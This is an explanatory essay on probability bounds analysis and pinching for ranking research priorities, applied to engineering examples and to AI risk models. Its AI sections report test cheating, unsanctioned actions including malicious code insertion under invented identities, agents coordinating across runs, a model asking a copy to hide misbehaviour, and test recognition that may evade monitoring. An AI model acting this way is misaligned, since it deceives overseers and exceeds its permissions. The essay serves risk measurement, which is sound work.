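Designers often have to compare two designs whose performance depends on the same uncertain inputs. In *Probability Bounds Analysis as a general approach to sensitivity analysis in decision making under uncertainty*, Aughenbaugh and Paredis (2007) bound the difference between the two expected payoffs. If the difference can't change sign within those bounds, one design is at least as good as the other whatever the true inputs are. If it can, the choice depends on information that the designer doesn't have.

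Bounding each design's payoff separately would lose information. If one design's payoff is t and the other's is t − 1, where t depends on the air temperature and lies in [0, 10], their ranges overlap almost completely. But both designs would face the same temperature, so the first is always better by 1.

In Aughenbaugh and Paredis's example, the first design's advantage over the second is

g = 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 3,

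where x₁ lies in [3, 5] with a best guess of 4, and x₂ lies in [2, 7] with a best guess of 5. The usual method in decision analysis varies one input at a time and keeps the other at its best guess. It gives an advantage between −16 and −1, so the second design appears to be better in every case. Probability bounds analysis varies both inputs together and gives [−18, 1]. If x₁ is 5 and x₂ is 2, the first design is better.

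The one-at-a-time method can therefore miss a real doubt about the choice. Bounding can create a false one, because a repeated variable can widen the calculated range until it includes zero. The designer may then pay for research that the choice doesn't need. Aughenbaugh and Paredis think that this false alarm may be the better error when failure is costly, but that in other applications a delay may cost more than it saves.

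They use the example to test whether the choice is secure, and discuss pinching separately as a way to decide what to study. Pinching the two inputs in the example shows how far the answers to these two questions can differ. Fixing x₂ at its best guess reduces the width of the advantage by 79%, almost four times the 21% reduction from fixing x₁. But a study of either input would settle the choice in favour of the second design if it confirmed the best guess. So would any value of x₁ below 4.5, or any value of x₂ above about 2.33.

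### What a real study could achieve, and at what cost

Most research cannot produce an exact value. Suppose the main pump's true failure probability is 0.03 and the owner collects records covering 400 pump-years. A typical 95% confidence interval would be about [0.013, 0.047], and using it in place of [0.01, 0.05] would reduce the width of the risk range by 9%. With 4,000 pump-years, the reduction would be 39%, compared with 53% from an exact value. A confidence interval can also miss the true value, so the resulting risk range is no longer guaranteed to contain the true risk.

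The remedy is to pinch each input to the range that a particular study could plausibly reach. The counterpart in value-of-information analysis is the expected value of sample information, which replaces the exact value in the EVPPI with the results that a study of a given design might produce. *Value of Information Analytical Methods*, a task force report from the health economics society ISPOR, describes how to calculate it and subtract the cost of the study.

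Ranking inputs by percent reduction also ignores differences in cost. Aughenbaugh and Paredis advise designers to start with the inputs that could most change the choice, provided that information about each costs the same. When costs differ, an analyst can divide each reduction by the cost of achieving it. If an exact value costs $400,000 for the main pump and $100,000 for the backup, the reductions per $100,000 are 13 and 47 percentage points, so the backup comes first. Comparing the EVPPI with cost also puts the backup first if the distributions are uniform and the third pump costs $1 million a year. Over 20 years, without discounting, the main pump's study is worth $625,000 and the backup's $444,000, which leaves $225,000 and $344,000 after costs.

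But a study can have the best ratio and still be too small to affect the decision. A $1,000 check of old records that narrows the risk bound by 2% has a better ratio than either study, yet it could not lower the upper end from 0.02 to a tolerance limit of 0.01. It makes more sense to identify the studies that could settle the decision and then compare their costs.

If no affordable study could settle whether the risk is below the limit, someone still has to decide with a range that straddles it. Dubois and Guyonnet (2011), in *Risk-informed decision-making in the presence of epistemic uncertainty*, propose a single index for this stage, when nobody can collect more evidence. Like the Hurwicz criterion, which averages the best and worst cases, the index uses an optimism coefficient, the weight the decision-maker gives the favourable end. For the pumps, a weighted average of 0.001 and 0.02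 falls below a limit of 0.01 if the weight on 0.001 is more than about 53%. This puts the subjective judgement at the end of the analysis, where others can see it, instead of in the input distributions.

### When the original bounds are wrong

Every pinch value lies inside the current bounds, so pinching doesn't count the value of a study discovering that those bounds are wrong. Lye and colleagues' work on the 2019 NASA challenge shows that this can happen. The EVPPI also omits this value if the analyst's distributions give no probability to values outside the bounds.

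The gap matters most when the analysis seems to show that research is unnecessary. With a tolerance limit of 0.025, the pumps' whole baseline is acceptable, so no pinch can change the decision. But in the earlier example of wrong bounds, the true risk was 0.032, which would exceed the limit. Aughenbaugh and Paredis accept that their guarantee fails when the input bounds are too narrow, and note that every method of analysis has this problem.

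An analyst can widen each input until the decision changes. With a risk limit of 0.025, the main pump's upper limit would have to rise from 0.05 to 0.0625, or the backup's from 0.4 to 0.5, an increase of 25% in either case. If the engineers can't rule out an error of that size, they have a reason to check that pump's upper limit, even though the percent reduction doesn't show it.

Such a check may widen the risk range. If new records put the main pump's failure probability in [0.03, 0.12], the risk range becomes [0.003, 0.048], more than twice its original width. The owner would still be better informed, because the earlier range was wrong.

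### Evidence that widens a correct bound

New evidence can widen a bound even when the original one was correct. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) studied this effect, which they call dilation, in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*. The analyst starts with a set of possible probability distributions and updates each of them on the evidence. Dilation occurs if the new bounds on an event's probability strictly contain the old ones whatever the evidence turns out to be.

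Suppose a relief valve is stuck with a probability of exactly 0.05. A warning light has two possible wirings. With the correct one, the light is on if the valve is stuck and off if it isn't. With the reversed one, it does the opposite. The probability w that the wiring is correct lies somewhere in [0.1, 0.9], and the wiring has no connection with the state of the valve. If the light is on, the probability that the valve is stuck is

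0.05w / (0.05w + 0.95(1 − w)),

which ranges from 0.006 to 0.32. If the light is off, swapping w and 1 − w gives the same range. The engineer knew the probability exactly before looking at the light, and either reading leaves it uncertain by a factor of more than 50. With a tolerance limit of 0.1, the valve was acceptable before and is undecided afterwards.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that this conflicts with a familiar result for precise probabilities, that free information is worth acquiring before a final decision. Suppose a stuck valve costs $10 million and a replacement costs $1 million. Before looking at the light, the engineer keeps the valve, at an expected cost of $500,000. After either reading, keeping it could have an expected cost of up to $3.2 million. Looking at the light therefore leads an engineer who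 judges by the worst case to replace the valve, which doubles the expected cost to $1 million.

*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result about free information doesn't carry over to imprecise probabilities under the plausible existing decision theories. Whether free evidence can do harm depends partly on how someone handles a sequence of decisions. The supplement on imprecise value of information compares whole policies chosen in advance, including the policy of keeping the valve whatever the light shows. That policy still costs $500,000, so by this standard the light has no value but does no harm. However, the engineer has to keep the valve even after seeing the light, when replacing it looks safer.

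Pinching can't reveal dilation, because a valid pinch never widens an exact bound. It only removes some of the possible distributions, whereas evidence changes the distributions themselves. In the valve example, the baseline is a single number, 0.05, whatever w is, so a pinch can't narrow it.

To look for dilation, an analyst has to calculate the bound that each possible study result would produce. For the valve, these bounds show that someone should check the wiring before anyone relies on the light. If the check established that w is at least 0.6, the probability that the valve is stuck would lie in [0.07, 0.32] with the light on and in [0.006, 0.034] with it off. Both ranges are still wider than the original single number, but an unlit light would confirm that the valve is within the tolerance limit.

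## The imprecise inputs of an AI risk estimate

Models of AI risk multiply quantities that nobody has measured well. Some concern people, such as the number of criminals who would use an AI system to attack companies. Others are the system's capability, meaning what it can do when it tries or is directed to, and its propensity, meaning how often it does a harmful thing it is able to do. Tests provide some evidence about both, but the intervals they support are wide.

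### A cyberattack model with four factors

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine models built at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each one, the expected harm in a year is

harm = N × A × P × D,

where N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from a successful attack in dollars. P is itself a product of probabilities, because the attacker has to complete every step, such as getting into a network and then moving through it.

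The team estimated the factors first for attackers without useful AI, then for attackers with unrestricted access to AI at several levels of capability. It defined each level by the hardest task an AI system could complete on a hacking benchmark, either Cybench or BountyBench. No data connect benchmark scores to the factors, so the estimates came from cybersecurity experts. The team approached 43, and nine took part. For each factor and level, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed and revised their answers.

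The scenario of ransomware attacks on small companies alone required 50 of these estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model to simulate five cybersecurity experts. In the ransomware scenario, which had both human and simulated estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the human experts did, so bounds based on their answers may be too narrow.

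The team fitted a distribution to each answer and combined the factors by Monte Carlo simulation. For a quantity with limits a and b and most likely value m, the fitted distribution has a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6. With limits of 1 and 21 and a most likely value of 2, the mean is 5. Lowering only the upper limit, to 9, reduces the mean to 3. In a bounding analysis, the same change would lower only the upper end of the result. In two scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 appeared to reduce the risk, and Murray and colleagues think this was partly because the simulated experts gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the baseline had.

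### What the published sensitivity analyses measure

Murray, Quarks and their co-authors report two kinds of sensitivity result. One uses Shapley values, a way of dividing a total among its contributors, to show which factors account for the increase in harm when attackers use AI. When the factors are multiplied together, each one's share is the logarithm of the multiple by which it rises, divided by the sum of these logarithms. If AI multiplied the number of attackers by 1.5, the chance of success by 2 and the damage by 1.2, their shares would be 32%, 54% and 14%. No factor dominated across the nine scenarios. The shares don't measure uncertainty, since a factor could account for most of the estimated increase and still be known precisely.

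The other result concerns uncertainty. Borgonovo's delta index for a factor X is

δ = ½ E[∫ |f(y) − f(y | X)| dy],

where f(y) is the probability density of the total harm and f(y | X) is its density once X is known. The index averages over the possible values of X, as freezing does. It measures any change in the distribution, so learning X can score highly by shifting the estimate without narrowing it. The team found that fixing any single factor left much of the uncertainty unexplained and concluded that all four contribute similarly. The conclusion doesn't follow from that finding alone, since four unequal factors could also each be insufficient.

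In a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) come closer to the purpose of pinching. They suggest finding the parameter whose uncertainty matters most for the upper bound on risk and directing experiments there. They considered credal networks and Dempster-Shafer structures but chose ordinary Bayesian networks, noting that calculations with imprecise probabilities can be demanding. However, bounding a product of four positive factors only requires multiplying the four lower bounds together and the four upper bounds together. These two products bound the harm however the factors are related, whereas Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores any link between the chance of success and the number of attackers.

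*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies methods from nuclear power and aerospace to AI. It uses likelihood bands that span orders of magnitude. These bands are already intervals. It multiplies the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. If analysts knew each of the three probabilities only to within a factor of ten, they would know the product only to within a factor of 1,000.

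Two models of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, also vary their inputs. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) simulates failures like the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It correlates each input with whether a simulated incident occurs, and separately varies the model's coefficients by up to 25%. All the inputs are assumptions, so the correlations partly reflect the distributions the modellers chose. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) weakens one safeguard at a time for a warehouse robot and a banking agent, then recalculates the risk. Like pinching, this changes one input at a time, but it measures how much the system relies on each safeguard rather than how uncertain the modellers are about it.

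### Pinching an AI risk model

No published analysis appears to have applied pinching to an AI risk estimate, so this use of the method is a proposal. In the closest work, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that single probabilities hide how much of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is ignorance. He recommends two numbers from Dempster-Shafer theory, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it.

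For example, one group of forecasters put the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.25. That estimate could reflect evidence of strength 0.25 for extinction and 0.75 against it, which makes belief and plausibility both 0.25. It could also reflect evidence of only 0.001 for and 0.003 against, which makes belief 0.001 and plausibility 0.997. Lohn warns that belief and plausibility aren't always valid bounds on a probability, particularly when they combine conflicting sources. They describe the degree of ignorance about the outcome. Pinching would also show which inputs that ignorance comes from.

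SaferAI's four-factor formula is a convenient place to start. An analyst could represent each factor as an interval from its lowest to its highest plausible value, then pinch the factors one at a time, using the log ratio because the formula is a product. To preserve disagreement between experts, the analyst could use the envelope of their ranges instead of drawing an expert at random, as SaferAI does.

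But the experts' ranges are not guaranteed to contain the true values. If an expert is 80% confident in each of four ranges and the errors are independent, the chance that all four contain the truth is 41%. Murray, Quarks and their co-authors also checked whether the experts furthest from the group average gave wider ranges, and found that the correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

Different research could narrow each factor:

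- For the number of attackers and their attempts, investigators could use confidential incident records, since public reports miss many attacks, especially failed ones.
- For the chance of success, researchers could compare attack teams with and without AI. No one can realistically run such a trial with state spies attacking government targets.
- For damage, analysts could collect losses that victims don't publish and model rare, very large losses separately.

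The formula also omits the chance that safeguards keep attackers from using the AI's full capabilities. The team left this out because attackers can currently get around most safeguards. If safeguards improve, this chance would become a fifth factor, with attempts to break the safeguards as evidence.

### An interval for capability

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, estimates their 50% time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In a June post, METR (2026) gives three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated. It exploited bugs in the tests or used prohibited methods, and in one case it extracted hidden code containing details of the expected answer.

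| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The first two intervals together run from 5 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. Settling on METR's usual method would shrink that range by 73% on a log scale, without any new data about the model. The appropriate treatment depends on the risk. A company that wants working software gains nothing from a model that cheats on its tests, but finding and exploiting a bug may be the skill that matters if the concern is an agent breaking out of its restrictions.

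METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judges that the model's software and research abilities are not far beyond its rivals', but it doesn't turn that judgement into an interval. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so new long tasks that the model can't exploit would probably narrow the estimate more than further runs on the existing ones.

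Before a risk formula can use a time horizon, someone also has to estimate what it implies for the chance that an attack succeeds. As the benchmark tasks became harder, SaferAI's experts disagreed more about quantities such as the number of attackers, and more accurate benchmark scores would not resolve that disagreement.

A trial can measure a capability closer to the harm. Hong and colleagues' randomised trial of AI assistance in laboratory biology, published in February 2026, estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is compatible with AI somewhat reducing novices' chance of success or more than doubling it. Quadrupling the number of participants would roughly halve the interval's width on a logarithmic scale. If the central estimate stayed the same, the interval would then run from about 1.02 to 1.91 and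 would barely exclude no effect.

### An interval for propensity

For propensity, an analyst can start from a count of harmful actions in tests. In a cybersecurity exercise, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks. According to its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations over the internet in 10 of those runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

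Ten runs in 122 is a rate of 8.2%. If the runs are independent and share an underlying rate, an exact 95% interval for that rate is 4.0% to 14.6%. At the lower limit, the chance of seeing ten or more such runs is 2.5%, and at the upper limit, the chance of seeing ten or fewer is 2.5%.

However, the rates differed between models. GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned action in one run, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for the other nine.

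| Model | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.07% to 15% |
| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

An analyst estimating the risk from Mythos 5 should not use the pooled interval, because most of the range for Mythos 5 lies above it.

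The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The 122 runs therefore carry less information than 122 independent runs would. If they carried only as much as 61 independent runs, for example, the same rate would give an interval of 2.7% to 18.1%.

Even that wider interval applies only to the test conditions. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. These conditions probably raised the rate above what ordinary users would see, though the same behaviour occurred in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. Deployments with less oversight or more access to sensitive systems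 might be riskier. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

An analyst can represent this doubt by multiplying the test rate by a transfer factor, the ratio of the rate in deployment to the rate in the test. If the analyst can't rule out any ratio between 0.001 and 2, the propensity in deployment lies between 0.004% and 29%. On a log scale, the sampling interval accounts for only 15% of the width of this range and the transfer factor for the other 85%, so more runs of the same test could remove at most 15% of the width.

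*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews other tests for this kind of weakness. It judges each test by whether it measures the property it is supposed to, covers enough of that property, and applies outside the laboratory. The review finds only weak support for loss-of-control scenarios, in which people can no longer restrain an AI system. It attributes this to the immaturity of the tests and doesn't conclude that the risk is low, so the upper end of a risk interval based on this evidence stays high.

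To narrow the range of the transfer factor, researchers would have to vary the test conditions. They could repeat AISI's exercise with filters on, with explicit limits on internet use, or with correctly configured prompts, and see how much the rate changes. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests 13 models in four areas of risk, with five contained scenarios in each, and examines whether a score for each model and scenario predicts how often the model fails. Using many scenarios shows how much failure rates differ between situations, which repeated runs of a single scenario can't. But all the scenarios are simulations, because nobody can safely observe a real loss of control. The remaining step is for companies to monitor models doing real work and count harmful actions among ordinary tasks.

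### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, as Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025. Suppose a model shows signs of recognising the test in 40% of runs and takes a harmful action in 5% of the rest. The unrecognised runs then contribute 3 percentage points to its overall rate of harmful action. If we know nothing about how it would have acted in the other runs had it thought them real, they could add anywhere from 0 to 40 points, so the overall rate for the same tasks could be anywhere from 3% to 43%. More runs would not narrow this range.

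A model that recognises a test can distort the measured rate in either direction. It might hide harmful behaviour from its testers, or it might attack a target only because it believes the target is fictional. AISI found mixed evidence about what its agents believed and could not be certain when they understood that their actions were real.

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents including one in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such overt behaviour. It says it might become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A lower rate of misbehaviour in tests would then be a poor reason to lower the upper end of the propensity interval.

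Researchers could narrow this gap by making tests harder to distinguish from real work, or by reading a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. The second approach becomes less reliable if developers train models to produce reasoning that looks acceptable, and METR praises OpenAI for not doing so. METR also says that conventional pre-release testing cannot establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. For an outside analyst, the most useful pinch might therefore depend on access that only the developer can grant.

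### When a new model replaces the old one

Estimates of capability and propensity also go out of date quickly. METR earlier put the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI model, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. By METR's usual method, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is about four times as long, and the two ranges overlap only between 5 hours and 5 hours 50 minutes. The comparison is rough because METR probably used different versions of its task suite. Even so, if an analyst had kept the earlier range for the new model, it would probably have excluded the true value.

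A slow study can contribute less because its results go out of date. Hong and colleagues' trial tested models from mid-2025, and newer models were available by the time its results appeared. A larger trial would narrow the interval for the models it tested, but the analyst would have to widen that interval again to apply it to newer models. An estimate of a study's likely effect on the bound should therefore account for the uncertainty that will accumulate before anyone uses the result.

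SaferAI's design partly avoids this problem. The benchmark score is an input, so when a new AI model appears, the analyst can enter its score and keep the experts' estimates of what each score implies. The published results labelled "state of the art" use scores from October 2025, but the same risk models also estimate the harm from an AI system that completes every benchmark task. The benchmarks can't distinguish between systems that reach that level. Inputs about people also go out of date, since ransom payments can change greatly from year to year and criminals may adopt new methods. Research on how behaviour in tests relates to behaviour in deployment might remain useful for longer, if the relationship is similar from one AI model to the next.

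### Ranking questions by how much they would change a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute has ranked sources of uncertainty about AI risk in another way. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, about which future events would most change their views on AI risk. They turned the responses into 75 forecasting questions. Superforecasters then estimated the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 under different answers to those questions.

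A question is more informative the further its answer is expected to move the forecast. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 5% and gives some event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. The forecast would rise to 13% if the event happens and fall to 3% if it doesn't. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is still 5%, but the answer would move the forecast by 3.2 percentage points on average. If the event had only a one in a thousand chance of happening, the answer would move the forecast by less than 0.1 points on average, even if the event would raise it to 50%.

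Eight superforecasters supplied the conditional forecasts. The average tree question due to resolve in 2030 was nine times as informative about extinction as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. This is promising evidence that structured interviews can find useful questions, but the scores depend on a small group's probability estimates. People who disagree about how AI might cause harm can also disagree about which questions matter. *conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how to compare these differences by asking several people for conditional forecasts of the same final outcome.

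"Value of information" in this work means the expected change in a forecast, which differs from both the percent reduction in a bound and the decision-theoretic gain defined earlier. A question can score well if either answer would move the forecast, even if the forecaster would be just as uncertain afterwards. Pinching doesn't need the probability of each answer, so it suits inputs known only as intervals, but it doesn't show which answer to expect. Interviews could identify inputs that a risk model has left out, and pinching could then measure how much learning about each one would narrow the model's bound.

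In August 2024, the forecasting platform Metaculus opened ten questions based on the institute's project to a wider group of forecasters. The series, *Conditional Trees* (2024), is due to run until 2100. Forecasters can update their answers as events unfold, but most inputs in the risk models, such as how a test rate relates to behaviour in deployment, will become clearer only if someone studies them.

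## Ranking capability and propensity uncertainties in a worked example

The small model below shows how an analyst could pinch an AI risk estimate and use the results to plan research. Its inputs are invented, so nobody should use the results to judge a real AI system. Even SaferAI's team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers from its nine cyber risk models for now.

### The model

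The model covers one AI system, one year and one kind of serious harm. A person may try to misuse the system and get past its safeguards, or the system may attempt harm itself without anyone detecting it in time. In either case, the attempt must then succeed. The yearly risk is

R = c(af + qg).

| Input | Meaning | Invented interval |
|---|---|---|
| c | Capability: chance that an unblocked harmful attempt succeeds | [0.01, 0.2] |
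| a | Misuse attempts: chance that someone makes a serious attempt in the year | [0.1, 0.5] |
| f | Safeguard failure: chance that the safeguards don't stop a misuse attempt | [0.05, 0.3] |
| q | Propensity: chance that the system itself attempts harm in the year | [0.001, 0.2] |
| g | Missed detection: chance that nobody catches the system's own attempt in time | [0.1, 0.4] |

Capability and propensity need separate inputs because a system can be high in one and low in the other. The AI safety centre CeSIA gives the example of a system that can write malicious code when told to but never does so unprompted. If c is 0.2 and q is 0.001, the system's own attempts add at most 0.2 × 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.00008 to the risk, while misuse can add up to 0.03.

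*PropensityBench* provides evidence of the opposite case. It gave AI models simulated versions of dangerous tools in 5,874 test scenarios. Under pressure, the models frequently chose high-risk tools for actions they could not have carried out unaided. If q is 0.2 and c is only 0.01, the system's own attempts add at most 0.0008.

The risk rises with every input, so two calculations give the baseline bound:

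- Lower end: 0.01 × (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.1) = 0.01 × 0.0051 = 0.000051
- Upper end: 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.2 × 0.23 = 0.046

The yearly risk is therefore between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 22, and the bound is 0.045949 wide.

The formula adds the two pathways' probabilities, which double-counts the chance that both cause harm. PTC's *Cut Set Summation*, a manual page for fault-tree software, calls this kind of sum acceptable when the probabilities are small but warns that it can exceed 1 when they are large. Here the error is small. At the upper end, misuse contributes 0.03 and the system's own attempts 0.016, for a sum of 0.046. If the two are independent once the inputs are known, the exact risk is 0.03 + 0.016 − 0.03 × 0.016 = 0.0455. Using the exact formula would change each of the percent reductions below by less than one percentage point and would not change the midpoint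 ranking.

### Pinching each input to its midpoint

Fixing c at 0.105, the midpoint of the capability interval, and leaving the other inputs unchanged gives a lower end of 0.105 × 0.0051 = 0.000536 and an upper end of 0.105 × 0.23 = 0.02415. The width falls from 0.04595 to 0.02361, a reduction of 100 × (1 − 0.02361/0.04595) = 48.6%. The table gives the same calculation for each input.

| Input | Fixed at | Risk after the pinch | Width | Reduction |
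|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, capability | 0.105 | [0.000536, 0.02415] | 0.02361 | 48.6% |
| f, safeguard failure | 0.175 | [0.000176, 0.03350] | 0.03332 | 27.5% |
| a, misuse attempts | 0.3 | [0.000151, 0.03400] | 0.03385 | 26.3% |
| q, propensity | 0.1005 | [0.000151, 0.03804] | 0.03789 | 17.5% |
| g, missed detection | 0.25 | [0.000053, 0.04000] | 0.03995 | 13.1% |

The reductions sum to 133%, as they can when inputs multiply one another.

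Capability ranks first because it multiplies both pathways, while each of the other inputs affects only one. Published models can contain a similar shared factor. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate harm from cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success for each pathway, then adding the pathways. They multiply the result by a factor for how the developer releases the model, for example through a public interface or as a file that anyone can copy and modify. They consider their evidence weakest for this factor. Their values are also illustrative, but uncertainty about this factor would widen the range for total harm much as uncertainty about c does here, because both factors multiply every pathway.

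The midpoint is an odd pinch value for propensity, because the interval for q spans more than two powers of ten and its midpoint, 0.1005, is about a hundred times its lower limit. An analyst who thinks in powers of ten might instead fix each input at its geometric midpoint, the square root of the product of its limits, which is 0.014 for q. The reductions become 78% for c, 39% for f, 36% for a, 32% for q and 17% for g. The order is the same, but propensity is now close behind misuse attempts.

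### Why the ranking is not robust

The ranking is much less settled when we try every value in each interval. In this model, the width after a pinch rises steadily with the value chosen, so the reduction is largest at the lower end of each interval and smallest at the upper end.

| Input | Reduction at the highest value | Reduction at the lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| c | 2.1% | 95.1% |
| f | 0.5% | 54.4% |
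| a | 0.4% | 52.2% |
| q | 0.4% | 34.6% |
| g | 0.0% | 26.1% |

All five ranges overlap, so no input's rank is certain. If capability is 0.2 and the chance of missed detection is 0.1, learning g, which ranks last at the midpoints, would narrow the bound by 26.1%, while learning c, which ranks first, would narrow it by only 2.1%.

Averaging over the possible values doesn't resolve this. The width is linear in each input, so the equally weighted average reduction equals the reduction at the midpoint. An index based on that average would reproduce the midpoint ranking and wouldn't show the overlap.

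Much of the overlap comes from measuring uncertainty by width. Fixing c at 0.2 raises the lower end of the risk from 0.000051 to 0.00102, a factor of 20, but hardly changes the width. The log of the ratio of the upper end to the lower end reflects this rise in full. Before pinching, the upper end is 902 times the lower. Fixing c at any value divides this ratio by 20, so its log falls by log 20 / log 902 = 44.0%. For any input that multiplies everything else, the percentage reduction likewise doesn't depend on the value at which the input is fixed.

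| Input | Reduction in the log ratio over all pinch values |
|---|---|
| c | 44.0% |
| f | 11.5% to 26.1% |
| a | 10.8% to 23.4% |
| q | 6.2% to 23.4% |
| g | 0.8% to 4.4% |

By this measure, capability always ranks first and missed detection always ranks last, but the other three inputs could come in any order. An analyst who wants to know the risk to within a power of ten should study capability, but one comparing the risk with a fixed limit may not care that the lower end rose from 0.00005 to 0.001 if both values are far below that limit.

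### Testing the bound against a tolerance limit

Suppose a regulator sets a tolerance limit of 0.01 a year, which the baseline bound straddles. The table shows how far each input could move the bound if the analyst fixed only that input, at its most or least favourable value.

| Input | Upper end at the most favourable value | Lower end at the least favourable value |
|---|---|---|
| c | 0.0023 | 0.00102 |
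| f | 0.0210 | 0.00030 |
| a | 0.0220 | 0.00025 |
| q | 0.0301 | 0.00025 |
| g | 0.0340 | 0.00005 |

Capability is the only input that can bring the whole bound under the 0.01 limit when pinched alone. Pinching it to a value c makes the upper end 0.23c, which is at most 0.01 if c is at most 0.043. Values this low make up about 18% of the interval for c, but that share isn't the probability that c is this low. Pinching any other single input can't do this because it leaves one pathway unchanged. Misuse alone could account for a risk of 0.03 and the system's own attempts for 0.016, both above the limit.

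No result for a single input could prove that the risk is above the limit, since every figure in the last column is well below 0.01. Results for two inputs couldn't prove it either. Proof would require bad results for capability and both other inputs in the same pathway. For example, the lower end is 0.030 with c, a and f at their highest values, and 0.017 with c, q and g at theirs. One study might therefore satisfy a regulator who requires proof of safety before release, but a regulator who needs proof of danger before intervening would have to wait for at least three.

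Two findings can show that the risk is acceptable without any further knowledge of capability, provided they concern different pathways. Fixing f and q at their lowest values gives an upper end of

0.2 × (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.4) = 0.0051,

although f alone leaves it at 0.021 and q alone at 0.030. Together they reduce the width by 89%, which is simply the sum of their separate reductions. By that measure the two inputs don't interact, yet neither finding is enough to meet the limit without the other.

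The values can be somewhat higher, as long as 0.5f + 0.4q is at most 0.05. For example, f could be 0.06 and q could be 0.05. But fixing a and f, which both belong to the misuse pathway, cannot bring the upper end below 0.017.

The calculation also turns a risk limit into a capability threshold. Murray and colleagues point out that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what their models can do, not for the actual risk. In this model, the acceptable level of capability depends on the safeguards. If nothing more is known about the other inputs, c must be no higher than 0.043. If tests showed that f is at most 0.1 and q at most 0.05, c could be as high as 0.14.

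### The assumption that gives capability its place

The model uses one value of c for both pathways, which may be wrong because a person using the system as a tool brings skills and accomplices, while a system acting alone may have better access to the company's computers. If the two chances of success are unrelated, they need separate inputs, each in [0.01, 0.2]. The baseline bound stays the same, but fixing the misuse input at its midpoint reduces the width by 32.0%, and fixing the autonomous input reduces it by 16.6%. Fixing either input alone cannot bring the bound within the limit, because it again leaves the other pathway unchanged.

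An analyst who believes that one capability serves both pathways has to change it in both at once. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, similarly says that when the same data determine the probabilities of several events in a probabilistic calculation, the analyst must correlate the uncertainties about those probabilities. It would be worth checking how strongly success in assisted attacks correlates with success in autonomous ones before ranking capability first.

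Links between other inputs may matter too. A system with little capability is probably also worse at avoiding detection, so a low result for c might justify a lower upper limit for g. Pinching c alone would then understate how much the capability study could narrow the risk bound.

### What two less than perfect studies might achieve

No test will reveal an exact value of c. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises. A partial pinch is therefore more realistic.

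Suppose one study could narrow c to [0.03, 0.1], and another could narrow f to [0.05, 0.1].

| Study | Lower end | Upper end | Reduction in width |
|---|---|---|---|
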